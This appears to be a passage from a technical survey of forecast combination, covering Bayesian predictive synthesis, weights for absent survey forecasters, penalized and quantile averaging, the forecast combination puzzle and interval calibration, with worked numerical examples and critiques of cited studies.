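In the earlier example of A and B, the combined mean is 2.4 and the variance is 0.38. If the outcome is 3.0, the second block moves A's state from 2.0 to 2.0 + 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6/0.38 = 2.24 on average, and B's from 3.0 to 3.16. The forecasters' stated uncertainty therefore accounts for part of the forecast error, and only the rest counts as evidence about the weights. If a forecaster's density is very narrow, its state barely moves. If every density is a single point, the states are fixed and the model becomes the random-walk regression on point forecasts.

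To forecast the next period, the program takes each posterior draw, moves the variance and the weights one step ahead, draws a state from each forecaster's new density, then draws the outcome. For several periods ahead, McAlinn and West prefer to fit a separate model to each horizon. A four-quarter model uses the densities issued four quarters before each outcome, so its weights reflect the forecasters' skill at that horizon. The disadvantage is that each horizon needs its own MCMC run.

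### The original test on American inflation

McAlinn and West forecast quarterly American inflation with four regressions whose coefficients also change over time. Two use only past inflation, one from the previous quarter and the other from the previous three. The other two add interest rates and unemployment, one with a single lag and the other with three. Their data start in 1961. They train the four models on the quarters up to early 1977, train the combination on the quarters from then through 1989, and test on the 100 quarters from 1990 to 2014.

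Dynamic BPS had a mean squared error at least 10% lower than each of the four models and every other combination, both one and four quarters ahead. The other combinations included BMA, Billio and co-authors' method, and equally weighted linear and logarithmic pools. BPS also had better log scores.

Three features of the test probably favour BPS. It uses the revised data available in 2015, not the figures forecasters had at the time. McAlinn and West chose the discount factors (0.95 for the weights one quarter ahead and 0.99 four quarters ahead) because they forecast well, although nearby values did not change their conclusions. The four models are also closely related, which likely makes their errors similar, so an intercept that follows shared errors is especially useful. Survey forecasters, who use different data and judgement, are a harder case.

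### Weights that respond to circumstances

A random walk lets weights drift but doesn't explain the drift, and it adapts slowly to a sudden break. *Predictive Density Combination Using Bayesian Machine Learning* (Chernis, Hauzenberger and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random walk with regression trees. A tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about observed variables, called weight modifiers, which can describe a forecaster, such as the size of the last error, or the economy, such as the state of the business cycle. The answers give a prior mean for the weight, and the actual weight is normally distributed around that mean.

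All forecasters and periods share the same questions. Two forecasters who give the same answers share a prior mean, so their weights differ only by the scatter the prior allows. This is partial pooling again, but the groups are also estimated from the data.

In a simulated example, one forecaster is nearly right for the first 200 periods and the other for the next 150. The modifiers are the date and each forecaster's latest squared error and CRPS. The fitted tree gives a weight of 0.70 to any forecaster whose last squared error was below 1.8. If the squared error was larger but the CRPS was below 1.3, the weight is 0.05. If both were large, the weight is 0.72 from period 201 onwards and at most 0.15 before. The tree therefore dates the break exactly, but only with hindsight, because the fit uses all 350 periods. Someone fitting the tree in period 205 would have had only a few observations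 from after the break.

Chernis and colleagues also apply the method to euro-area GDP growth, using the European Central Bank's survey, and to American inflation, using many small regressions. A single tree did as well as, and sometimes better than, a sum of up to 250, which suggests that the weights need only a few changes. The gains came mainly from volatile periods, namely the global financial crisis for GDP and the years after the pandemic for inflation. In the later inflation period the weights changed mostly with the date, whereas business-cycle indicators mattered more before. Weights that depend on the date can't anticipate the next change.

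### Looking at forecasts that have not come due

Luo and colleagues use the forecasts for coming periods as information about the weights. To the random walk of Billio and co-authors they add a measure of how much each model differs from the others:

hidden number_t = θ_0 + θ_1 · hidden number_{t−1} + θ_2 · diversity_t + noise

A model's diversity is its share of the total squared distance between all pairs of forecasts. For forecasts of 40, 42 and 50, the shares are 0.31, 0.20 and 0.49. The coefficients lie between −1 and 1 and also change over time. A particle filter with 1,000 particles updates them together with the hidden numbers.

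In their applications θ_2 was always positive, so models that differed from the rest gained weight. The method of Su and colleagues penalizes such models instead. Both rules therefore need the past record to distinguish better information from error.

The reported gains are very large. For one-month-ahead forecasts of the real price of oil from 1992 to 2024, the root mean squared error was 2.24 for both equal weights and the best single model, 1.51 with Billio and co-authors' weights, and 1.34 with the diversity term. All these combinations use nonnegative weights that sum to one, so a 40% reduction would require shifting weight to the right model month after month.

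The published algorithm suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the forecasts may use the outcomes they are meant to predict. In each period, the algorithm reweights the particles by how well they fit the outcome y_t, resamples them if necessary, and then computes the forecast of y_t from the average weights. If the program follows that order, each forecast depends on the outcome it is meant to predict. Luo and colleagues also choose the starting values of θ_1 and θ_2 by searching for the lowest CRPS, apparently on the series they are forecasting. For oil, the starting value of θ_1 is about −0.9, so a model with a high weight in one month tends to get a low one in the next. It would be odd for forecasting skill to alternate this way. The test gives little evidence for the diversity term until someone reruns it with each forecast computed before the particles are reweighted.

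### Weights that depend on the outcome itself

One forecaster may describe ordinary periods well and another the extremes. An outcome-dependent pool lets the weight on each forecaster's density vary with the outcome y, so one density can supply the centre of the combined forecast and another the tails. Johnson and West (2018) showed in *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis* that such pools are a special case of BPS. Their synthesis function mixes the hidden states with a baseline density, and the probability of choosing forecaster j depends on z_j.

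In one example, the decision maker starts from a standard normal baseline and gives a single forecaster a weight of at most 0.5. The weight falls as the forecast moves away from its expected value of zero. A forecast of 1 with a variance of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.30, and a forecast of 2 with the same variance gets 0.08. With several forecasters, the weight can also fall when a forecaster's state is too close to what the others imply, since close agreement may be a sign of herding.

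*Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis*, published in October 2026, identifies a weakness in these bell-shaped weights. Their maxima are fixed and sum to one, but if forecaster 1 is right for every negative outcome and forecaster 2 for every positive one, both weights would need a maximum of one. In simulations the estimated bells become so wide that the weights hardly vary with the outcome. The paper instead uses the exponential formula, with a linear or quadratic score for each forecaster, so that all the weight can shift from one forecaster to the other.

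One simulation had a switch at zero, 1,000 observations and two biased forecasters. The log score (lower is better) was 2.07 for the best constant-weight pool, 1.83 for the bell-shaped weights and 1.82 for the linear score. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from correcting the forecasters' biases, which both BPS versions do, rather than from the more flexible weights. In another simulation, with only ten observations, the constant-weight pool did best. Each setting has only one simulated dataset, so small differences mean little.

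The paper also combines an expert's five quantile forecasts of revenue at two cinemas, treating each quantile as a separate forecaster. The exponential weights scored best at both cinemas, but the test covers only 26 film programmes at one and 21 at the other. The model assumes independent observations, so no version yet lets the weights change over time.

### When forecasters skip a round

So far we have assumed that every forecaster reports in every period, which is rarely true in surveys. More than 130 forecasters have taken part in the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters since it began. Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, study its forecasts of euro-area inflation one year ahead and find that more than half of the forecasters do not take part regularly. Their main test uses a core panel of the 16 who submitted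 most often, and even these have long gaps.

When forecasters miss a round, the usual remedy is to drop them and rescale the other weights to sum to one. Suppose four forecasters expect inflation of 1.8%, 1.9%, 2.0% and 3.1%, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The equally weighted pool has a mean of 2.2% and a standard deviation of 0.72. If the forecaster at 3.1% skips the next round and the others don't change their forecasts, the mean falls to 1.9% and the standard deviation to 0.51. A central bank using the pool would see lower expected inflation and much less uncertainty only because one forecaster was absent.

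Reusing an absent forecaster's last density avoids the jump at first. But like the AR(1) imputation in the revenue model, it does not use what the other forecasters have reported since.

Johnson and colleagues keep the absent forecaster in the model. Dynamic BPS already has a hidden state for each forecaster, so when a density is missing they average over that state, given the states of the forecasters who did report:

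α(y | z_present) = ∫ α(y | z_present, z_absent) m(z_absent | z_present) dz_absent

Here m is the decision maker's joint prior for the states. If m is normal, the result is another regression with two adjustments. The present forecaster's weight rises by B times the absent forecaster's weight, where B is the slope from a regression of the absent state on the present one. The intercept rises by the absent forecaster's weight times the constant term from that same regression.

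Suppose A has a weight of 0.6 and C has 0.4. Last quarter A forecast 2.0 and C forecast 2.3, so the combined forecast was 2.12. This quarter A forecasts 2.1 and C does not reply. Rescaling gives A a weight of one and a combined forecast of 2.10, so the combined forecast falls even though A raised its forecast. Now suppose instead that last quarter's forecasts are the prior means of the two states, which have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9. C's expected state is then 2.3 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 2.39, and the combined forecast is 0.6 × 2.1 + 0.4 × 2.39 = 2.22. In the adjusted regression, A's weight is 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.96 and the intercept is 0.20.

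The forecast also becomes less certain without C. If σ² = 0.25 and every density and prior state has a variance of 0.25, the forecast's standard deviation rises from 0.62 to 0.70. If the correlation were zero, A's weight would stay at 0.6, and C would contribute a constant 0.4 × 2.3 = 0.92 through the intercept.

Johnson and colleagues' printed formula for the intercept uses the current means of the forecasters who are present, but the derivation requires their prior means. Used as printed, the formula would cancel the extra weight on A in the quarter when C leaves, and C would count as 2.3. Their formula for forecasters who enter uses the prior means.

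When a forecaster joins, the model reverses the calculation it uses when one leaves. The newcomer's weight needs a prior, whose mean can be zero, 1/m or, for a returning forecaster, its last value before they left. The model then lowers the weights of related forecasters and shifts the intercept so that averaging over the newcomer's state recovers the earlier forecast.

### Results on the European Central Bank's survey

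The test uses 99 quarters. The first 42, up to mid-2010, are training data, with gaps filled by interpolation for every method. In the remaining 57, only the methods that rely on imputation fill gaps. The table shows the root mean squared error (RMSE) relative to equal weights and the total log-score gain over equal weights, where higher is better. The ranges for BPS cover the three priors for newcomers.

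| Method | Inflation: relative RMSE | Inflation: log-score gain | Unemployment: relative RMSE | Unemployment: log-score gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on those who reported | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Last density carried forward | 1.03 | −8.4 | 1.05 | −3.2 |
| Gaps filled with forecaster's own mean | 1.05 | 2.2 | 1.35 | 7.6 |
| Weights from past squared errors | 1.00 | −0.9 | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| BPS, correlation 0 | 1.13 to 1.16 | 30 to 31 | 0.62 to 0.70 | 13 |
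| BPS, correlation 0.5 | 0.92 to 0.93 | 32 to 33 | 0.92 to 0.98 | 7 to 8 |
| BPS, correlation 0.99 | 0.92 to 0.93 | 32 to 33 | 0.95 to 1.07 | 5 to 6 |

With the correlation of 0.99 that Johnson and colleagues chose, BPS forecast inflation with 7% to 8% lower error than equal weights did. Its total log score over 57 quarters was about 32 higher, which means that it gave the outcomes about 1.8 times as much density on average. With 20 forecasters instead of 16, the log-score gain was about the same, but the error was usually only 1% to 4% lower.

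The correlation is assumed, not estimated, and opposite values work best for the two variables. A correlation of zero makes BPS clearly less accurate than equal weights for inflation, but it is by far the best choice for unemployment. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to faster adaptation, but the correlation determines how an absent forecaster's weight is redistributed to the others, not how quickly the weights change. Users would need a way to choose the correlation before seeing the results. One option is to estimate it from the forecasters' past errors, which are strongly correlated in this survey.

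The comparison with equal weights also can't separate the effect of how dynamic BPS treats absent forecasters from the effects of its other advantages. The inflation gains came mostly from the pandemic and the surge in inflation that followed. During the surge the model shifted weight sharply towards its intercept, which suggests that the intercept was correcting a downward bias shared by all the forecasts. The error variance has a discount factor of 0.9, so the forecast density could widen within a few quarters, while an equally weighted pool depends on the uncertainty that forecasters report. The intercept and the discounting would both have helped even if no forecasters had been absent.

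Johnson and colleagues did not benchmark against standard BPS because it needs a fixed panel and nobody in the sample reported every quarter. They could have isolated the effect of their adjustment by comparing it with a version of BPS that filled each gap with the average of that quarter's other forecasts. They attribute much of the density gain to the extra variance that the model adds when a forecaster is absent, but the sampler in their supplement adjusts only the weights and the intercept, so the extra variance may not have contributed.

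They call the BPS densities better calibrated, but their only evidence is the log score. They don't report interval coverage, so the densities might still need recalibrating.

The method also assumes that a forecaster's absence carries no information. In this survey, forecasters who take part more often tend to have smaller errors, so absence is probably not random. If forecasters also skip rounds when they are least sure of their views, averaging over the hidden state will understate the uncertainty in those quarters.

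## Comparison with frequentist combination methods

Most of the tests so far have used equal weights as the benchmark, but frequentist statistics offers other methods to compare against. It treats the weights as fixed but unknown numbers and judges a method by how it would perform over many repetitions of the record, so it needs no prior. The example with forecasters A and B shows what the main methods produce. It has twelve periods, a known σ of 0.5 and a least-squares weight of 0.8 on A. The new forecasts are 2.0 from A and 3.0 from B.

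| Method | Weight on A | 90% interval for the weight | Point forecast | 90% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | None | 2.50 | 1.68 to 3.32 |
| Least squares, weights sum to one | 0.80 | 0.33 to 1.27 | 2.20 | 1.25 to 3.15 |
| Least squares on the simplex | 0.80 | None from the optimizer | 2.20 | 1.38 to 3.02 |
| Least squares with a penalty towards equal weights | 0.60 | None from the optimizer | 2.40 | 1.58 to 3.23 |
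| Bayesian, normal prior with standard deviation 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.33 to 0.87 | 2.40 | 1.54 to 3.27 |

The methods without an interval for the weight give plug-in prediction intervals, whose width reflects only σ.

### Weight uncertainty without a prior

A forecaster can measure uncertainty about the weights without Bayes' theorem. The standard error of the least-squares weight is 0.5/√3 = 0.289, and 1.645 standard errors either side of 0.8 give the 90% confidence interval. The forecast variance of the next outcome is 0.25 + (2.0 − 3.0)² × 0.289² = 0.333, which gives the prediction interval of 1.25 to 3.15. The forecast variance formula is the same as the one for the posterior predictive variance, with the squared standard error in place of the posterior variance. A flat prior over all possible weights would give the same numbers.

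A 90% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true weight in 90% of repeated records, whereas a 90% credible interval contains the weight with probability 0.9, given the observed record and the prior.

If σ is unknown, least squares estimates it too. The sum of squared errors at w = 0.8 was 2.75, so the estimate of σ² is 2.75/11 = 0.25. A Student-t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom then replaces the normal. The interval for the weight becomes 0.28 to 1.32, and the prediction interval becomes 1.16 to 3.24.

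The bootstrap does the same job without assuming normal errors:

1. Draw twelve periods at random, with replacement, from the twelve in the record.
2. Estimate the weight from the drawn periods.
3. Combine the new forecasts with this weight and add a randomly chosen past error.
4. Repeat a few thousand times.

The middle 90% of the weights from step 2 is a confidence interval, and the middle 90% of the results from step 3 is a prediction interval. If errors persist from one period to the next, as they did for the airline, the forecaster should resample blocks of consecutive periods instead.

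### Weights at zero or one, and short records

Both methods can fail when the weights must stay on the simplex. If B adds nothing to A, the best weight on A is exactly 1. The unconstrained estimate then exceeds 1 in half of all records, and the constraint sets it to 1. In the other half the estimate falls below 1, so the constrained estimate has a distribution that a standard error does not describe.

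The bootstrap doesn't reproduce it either. About 76% of bootstrap samples give a constrained weight of exactly 1 if the unconstrained estimate in the actual record is 1.2, but only 24% do if it is 0.8. More data doesn't help, because the estimate's distance from 1 and its standard error shrink at the same rate. *Risk and resampling under model uncertainty* (2008) describes the same problem for model averaging, where the bootstrap fails for many estimators because they are not smooth functions of the data or not approximately normal. Its remedy is a weighting scheme that stays close to the estimate from the largest model.

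Canen and Song (2025), in *Simple Inference on a Simplex-Valued Weight*, give a frequentist method that works even when some weights are zero. It tests whether the data are compatible with each candidate set of weights being the best on the simplex. If every weight is positive, the squared error must be flat in every direction along the simplex. If a weight is zero, the squared error must not fall as that weight increases. The test statistic measures how far the data depart from these conditions, and the confidence set contains every candidate whose statistic is below a chi-squared limit. In the example, the 90% confidence set runs from 0.33 to 1.

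In simulations with three to seven groups of 100 to 1,000 people each, the 95% sets contained the true weights 94.5% to 96.1% of the time when all the weights were positive, and 95.3% to 99.7% of the time when at least one was zero. The coverage guarantee holds only for large samples, so someone with twelve quarters of data cannot rely on it.

Short records cause problems even when the weights are not near the edges of their allowed range. With ten forecasters, an intercept and weights that sum to one, least squares estimates ten coefficients from twelve periods. That leaves two degrees of freedom, so a 90% interval extends 2.92 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.645. The bootstrap fails because estimating ten coefficients requires at least ten different periods, and twelve draws with replacement contain only 7.8 on average. About one bootstrap sample in twenty has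 at least ten.

A Bayesian model with a proper prior always produces a posterior, however short the record. In the example, a flat prior between 0 and 1 gives a 90% credible interval of 0.30 to 0.97. But an equal-tailed interval under this prior can never include 0 or 1, so it always excludes the true weight if B should get no weight.

An informative prior does more harm when it is wrong. With a prior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the 90% credible interval is little more than half as wide as the least-squares interval. Over repeated records, the credible interval contains the true weight 99.6% of the time if that weight is 0.5, 77% of the time if it is 0.8, and 24% of the time if it is 1.

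The prior's influence fades as the record grows. After 1,200 periods, the same prior moves the estimate only 2% of the way towards 0.5. But Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, warns that the weights in Bayesian model averaging (BMA) stay sensitive to the prior however large the sample. This happens because the marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over the prior. Doubling the width of a wide, flat prior on one model's parameter halves that model's marginal likelihood, whether there are 20 observations or 20,000.

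### Penalties as priors

Penalized least squares chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors plus a charge for departing from some preferred set of weights. Dividing this total by −2σ² turns the sum of squared errors into the normal log likelihood and the charge into a log prior, apart from constants. The penalized estimate is therefore a posterior mode:

| Method | Added penalty or restriction | Prior with the same posterior mode |
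|---|---|---|
| Least squares | None | Flat over all values |
| Least squares on the simplex | Non-negative weights that sum to one | Flat Dirichlet |
| Ridge towards equal weights | λ Σ(ω_j − 1/m)² | Normal with mean 1/m and variance σ²/λ |
| LASSO towards equal weights | λ Σ\|ω_j − 1/m\| | Laplace with mean 1/m and scale 2σ²/λ |
| Mallows averaging on the simplex | 2σ² Σ k_j ω_j | Density proportional to exp(−Σ k_j ω_j) |

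In the example, a ridge penalty with λ = 3.125 gives a weight of 0.597, which equals the posterior mean under the normal prior with standard deviation 0.2. Mallows averaging combines regression models, where model j has k_j coefficients. Zou and colleagues include it among the standard criteria. The prior it implies heavily favours simple models. Its density is e⁸ (about 3,000) times as high when all the weight is on a model with two coefficients as when all the weight is on a model with ten.

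Francis Diebold and Minchul Shin proposed the ridge and LASSO versions in 2019 and called them egalitarian. They also proposed a partially egalitarian LASSO, which first uses an ordinary LASSO to drop some forecasters and then shrinks the weights of the rest towards equality. According to *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025), Diebold and Shin noted that most of these methods effectively average either all forecasts or a subset of the best ones.

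The LASSO can return exactly equal weights because it reports a posterior mode. In the example, a Laplace prior on w with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2 gives a posterior mode of exactly 0.5 but a posterior mean of 0.58. A Bayesian model can give exact equality a positive posterior probability only if its prior does. Suppose the prior puts probability one half on w = 0.5 and spreads the other half over the usual normal distribution. After the twelve periods, the posterior mean of w is 0.55 and the probability of exact equality is 0.505, which is almost unchanged, so a record this short provides almost no evidence about whether the two forecasters deserve exactly equal weights.

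Penalized methods usually choose the shrinkage strength λ by cross-validation, which tests each value on data left out of the fit, and then treat the chosen value as known. A hierarchical model instead gives the corresponding parameter τ a prior and averages over it. Penalized methods also do not provide a standard error for the estimate, and the bootstrap has the same difficulty at the LASSO's exact zeros as at the edge of the simplex.

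### Quantile regression averaging

Jakub Nowotarski and Rafał Weron introduced quantile regression averaging in 2014 to forecast electricity prices. It builds a prediction interval directly from point forecasts. For the quantile at probability q, it chooses an intercept and weights that minimize the sum over past periods of

q·e if e ≥ 0, and (1 − q)·|e| if e < 0

where e is the outcome minus the combined forecast. For q = 0.95, an outcome above the line costs 19 times as much per unit as one below it, so the line settles where about 5% of past outcomes lie above it. A second regression with q = 0.05 gives the lower end of a 90% interval. The two best teams in the price track of the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition used variants of this method.

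The method needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, and each end of the interval has its own weights. Suppose the weights on forecasts A and B are 0.4 and 0.6 for the upper end and 0.6 and 0.4 for the lower end. The width of the interval is then a constant plus 0.2 times the difference B − A, so the interval is wider when B is above A and narrower when B is below A. If B is far enough below A, the lower end is above the upper end.

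Quantile regression averaging also has a Bayesian counterpart, since its estimates are posterior modes under flat priors and asymmetric Laplace errors. But quantile regression averaging treats the estimated weights as exact, and it needs a long record because few past outcomes lie near the ends of the interval. With twelve periods, the 5% line passes below or through every past outcome, and the 95% line passes above or through every one. If the regressions contained only an intercept, the interval would run from the smallest past outcome to the largest and contain the next one 11/13 of the time (about 85%). Estimating weights as well fits the lines more closely to past outcomes, which lowers the coverage further.

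### The forecast combination puzzle

Simple averages often forecast better than weighted combinations that ought to be more accurate, a pattern known as the forecast combination puzzle. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, credit the name to the economists James Stock and Mark Watson, who used it in 2004. The pattern predates the name and has continued since. Wang and colleagues report that the simple average outperformed the individual models in Spyros Makridakis's first forecasting competition, which covered 1,001 series in 1982. In the recent M4 competition, an equally weighted combination came third for yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts overall.

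The arithmetic of the two-forecaster example explains much of this. Let w* be the best possible weight on A and g² the average squared gap between the forecasts. Equal weights add (w* − ½)²g² to the expected squared error, because they are wrong by a fixed amount. Least squares adds about σ²/L, because its weight is noisy. In the example g² and σ² are both 0.25, and L is 12. The table gives the added error as a percentage of σ²:

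| Best weight on A | Equal weights | Least squares | Bayesian, normal prior with standard deviation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.6 | 1% | 8.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.8 | 9% | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| 1.0 | 25% | 8.3% | 12.3% |

Least squares forecasts better than equal weights only after 1/(w* − ½)² periods, where w* is the best weight. That is 11 periods if w* is 0.8, but 100 periods (25 years of quarterly data) if it is 0.6. The Bayesian weight does better than both when w* is 0.8, but worse than least squares when w* is 1. If the true weights follow the prior, the Bayesian weight adds 2.7% to the squared error on average, compared with 4% for equal weights and 8.3% for least squares. Steel notes that BMA predictions also minimize the squared error averaged over the prior.

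Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to this estimation error. When equal weights are the best weights, the mean squared error of the estimated combination exceeds that of the equal-weight average by approximately the average squared difference between the two combined forecasts. Smith and Wallis also support the common advice to ignore the covariance between forecasters' errors when estimating weights. For the pair with error variances of 1.0 and 1.5 and a covariance of 1.1, the full formula gives A a weight of 1.33, while omitting the covariance gives 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. The simpler weight has some bias but always lies between 0 and 1.

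Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) point out in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the usual derivation of the optimal weights treats them as fixed, although in practice they are random because they are estimated from data. If both forecasters are unbiased, the combination x_2 + ŵ(x_1 − x_2) has a bias equal to the covariance between ŵ and the gap x_1 − x_2, so it is biased whenever the estimated weight tends to be high in periods when the first forecast is above the second. The variance also rises, and Kim and colleagues give the added term as Var(ŵ)·Var(x_1 − x_2). In the example this is 0.0833 × 0.25 = 0.021, the same 8.3% of σ² as in the table.

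### Is it the weights or the models?

Zischke, Martin and colleagues (2022) dispute this diagnosis in *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts*. They study combinations in which the forecaster first estimates each model and then estimates the weights with the models held fixed, and they measure performance by the expected score on new data. They prove that in large samples, all the first-order variability in this performance comes from estimating the models and none from estimating the weights.

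The expected score is flat at the best weights, so a small error in a weight worsens the score by an amount proportional to the square of the error. In the example, a weight that is off by 0.1 adds 1% of σ² to the squared error. The score is not flat in the models' parameters, because the forecaster chose them to make each model good by itself rather than to make the combination good. A small error in those parameters therefore changes the combination's score in direct proportion. With n observations, estimation errors are typically of order 1/√n, so errors in the weights worsen the score by order 1/n, while errors in the parameters change it by order 1/√n.

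*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) explains why the standard test for comparing forecast combinations rarely finds a difference between two combinations of the same models with different weights: their errors are very similar. In simulations where the best weight was 0.25, the test compared equal weights with estimated weights and detected the difference less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. In another set of simulations, where equal weights were slightly wrong and each sample had 5,000 observations, the standard test rejected equal weights in 1% of samples using squared error and in none using the log score. A corrected test rejected them in 65% and 69%. The standard test works reliably only when the gap between the two sets of weights is large compared with 1/n^(1/4), where n is the sample size, so halving the detectable gap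 takes 16 times as much data.

Their remedy is to estimate the models and the weights together in one step. They combined two volatility models of daily returns on the S&P 500, an American stock index, and compared the average log density that each combination gave to the next day's return (higher is better):

| Combination | Average log density |
|---|---|
| Models first, then equal weights | 3.3481 |
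| Models first, then estimated weights | 3.3459 |
| Models and weights together | 3.3596 |

Equal weights beat the estimated weights by a statistically insignificant margin, an example of the forecast combination puzzle. The one-step combination beat both, with p-values below 0.0001, and gave about 1.2% more density per day than equal weights.

The two explanations conflict less than they appear to. The error from estimating weights that Smith and Wallis describe is of order 1/n, and the theorem of Zischke and colleagues leaves out terms of that size. Ignoring constants, 1/n and 1/√n are 0.01% and 1% for 10,000 daily returns but 8% and 29% for twelve quarters, so this error is negligible for the daily returns but not for the quarterly data. Noise in the models affects equal and estimated weights alike. It can explain why tests fail to distinguish the two, but it can't by itself make the equal-weight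 average more accurate.

One-step estimation cannot be used with a survey panel, because its members cannot be re-estimated. The proof that one-step estimation is better applies to large samples, and with a dozen models and forty quarters of data, estimating the models and weights together could easily overfit.

### What this means for intervals

If estimated weights are the main problem, an interval should include uncertainty about the weights. In the least-squares example, this widens the interval by 4% when the forecasts differ by 0.5, a typical gap, and by 15% when they differ by 1, and it doubles the interval's width when they differ by 3.

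If the models are the main problem, uncertainty about their parameters matters more. A forecaster with access to the models can put their parameters and the weights in one Bayesian model and sample them jointly, which is the Bayesian equivalent of one-step estimation. A forecaster who receives only point forecasts can't do this but may not need to. If the record contains forecasts made before the outcomes were known, their errors already include the effect of badly estimated parameters, so the estimate of σ² does too. If the record instead contains fitted values for the data used to estimate the models, the estimate of σ² will be too small, and no treatment of the weights will correct it.

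The large-sample theorem doesn't justify ignoring uncertainty in the weights either. It concerns average performance, but plug-in intervals are least accurate in the periods when forecasters disagree.

### When equal weights should win

Equal weights minimize the combined forecast's error variance exactly when every row of the error covariance matrix Σ has the same sum. The Bates–Granger weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹**1**, where **1** is a column of ones. If every row of Σ sums to c, then Σ**1** = c**1**, so Σ⁻¹**1** = **1**/c and all the weights are equal. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this condition the Golden Criterion in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* and state it as **1** being an eigenvector of Σ.

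Equal weights are optimal when every row of the error covariance matrix has the same sum. For two forecasters, this means equal error variances. With three or more, the variances can differ. For example, if forecaster 1 has an error variance of 1.0 and a covariance of 0.5 with each of the other two, and forecasters 2 and 3 have variances of 0.8 and a covariance of 0.7, every row sums to 2.0. Forecaster 1 is the least accurate but gets the same weight because its errors are less correlated with those of the others.

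Feng and colleagues use this idea to decide how far to shrink. They estimate optimal weights on one stretch of data, then mix them with equal weights in the proportion that gives the lowest squared error on a later stretch. They tested the method on the US equity premium, the return on shares above that on Treasury bills, from 1996 to 2019, combining forecasts from 13 single-predictor regressions.

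At a horizon of one month, the mixture reduced the squared error relative to the historical average by up to 5.41%, depending on how Feng and colleagues split the sample, while equal weights and optimal weights both did worse than the historical average. At three and six months, no method dominated. At 12 and 24 months, versions of the optimal weights that correct for bias and give more weight to recent data did best. The mixture gave equal weights a share close to one at short horizons and a smaller share at longer ones. When Feng and colleagues extended the data to the end of 2024, their method still performed best at one month, but by a smaller margin.

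Qian and colleagues object to treating the simple average as a safe default. They distinguish two situations. When a single forecaster is already about as good as any combination, the aim is to find that forecaster. When a combination can beat every individual, the aim is to estimate the best weights, which adds more unavoidable forecast error. For 10 forecasters and 120 periods, this extra error is, up to constants, about 0.21 for finding the best combination and 0.02 for matching the best individual.

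If one model is correct and the other only predicts the long-run mean, the equal-weight average remains less accurate than the correct model however long the record. In an example from Qian and colleagues, the average's squared error exceeds the correct model's by a quarter of the variance that the correct model explains, which is a 25% increase if that variance equals the noise variance. They suggest that published comparisons favour the average because researchers usually screen out poor forecasts first, which makes equal weights reasonable, and because few people write papers about the average losing. Sudden changes in the economy also make old records misleading. They propose including the simple average as a candidate in a method that looks for the best individual forecast.

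### Head-to-head results

The best test of Diebold and Shin's penalties uses 23 participants in the European Central Bank's survey and forecasts of euro-area growth in gross domestic product (GDP) over a year. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, extended the data to 2025. He also had AI coding agents search for a rule that sets the penalties from past data alone. Three independent searches tried 661 programs between them, using only the earlier period. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points:

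| Method | 2000–2016 | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.504 | 2.979 | 1.120 |
| Partially egalitarian LASSO, penalties chosen with hindsight | 1.400 | 2.964 | 1.075 |
| Best past average of up to six forecasters | 1.435 | 2.901 | 1.043 |
| Search 1 | 1.291 | 2.816 | 0.965 |
| Search 2 | 0.767 | 2.417 | 0.827 |
| Search 3 | 1.216 | 3.244 | 1.305 |

The LASSO beat equal weights by 7% in the first period but by only 0.5% in the second, even though Shin chose the penalties again with hindsight. Averaging up to six forecasters still beat equal weights by nearly 3%, although the method selects from 145,498 possible subsets. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* recommends such subset averages for density forecasts, where the partially egalitarian penalties generally take too much computation.

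All three searches clearly beat equal weights on the data available to them, but one was 9% worse on later data. The best rule no longer resembled the LASSO. It ranked the forecasters and corrected the combination for bias, so part of its advantage may come from the bias correction, which acts like an intercept. Shin cautions that the language model behind the agents may have learned about the later period in training. With only 36 quarters, none of the gains over equal weights was significant at the 5% level.

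In a much larger test, a neural network trained to combine two standard forecasting models also gained little over simple averaging. *The Simulacrum* (2026) reports that the network beat the best models in a published benchmark on a large archive of time series. But it beat the plain average of neural versions of the same two models in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Direct comparisons between Bayesian and frequentist weights are harder to interpret. In the revenue study, the prior kept the Bayesian weights almost equal, and on the European survey, dynamic Bayesian predictive synthesis had a time-varying intercept that equal weights lack. Clemen and Winkler's GNP forecasts allow a cleaner comparison, because their Bayesian and estimated weights used the same normal error model and differed only in the prior. On those forecasts, the Bayesian weights at best matched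 the simple average.

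## How often the intervals contain the outcome

Most of the comparisons so far rank methods by their forecast errors or scores. A forecaster who issues 90% intervals also claims that about 90% of them will contain the outcome, and anyone can check this by counting.

### What a Bayesian interval guarantees

If the true weights come from the prior and the outcomes come from the model, a 90% posterior predictive interval contains the next outcome with probability 0.9, however short the record. Gneiting and Ranjan (2013), in *Combining predictive distributions*, prove that a forecast is calibrated whenever it is the correct distribution of the outcome given some set of information, even a very small one. In one of their examples, the outcome has variance 1 around a mean that varies around zero with variance 1. To cover 90% of outcomes, a forecaster who knows the current mean needs intervals that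 reach 1.64 either side of it, while one who knows only the long-run distribution needs intervals that reach 2.33 either side of zero.

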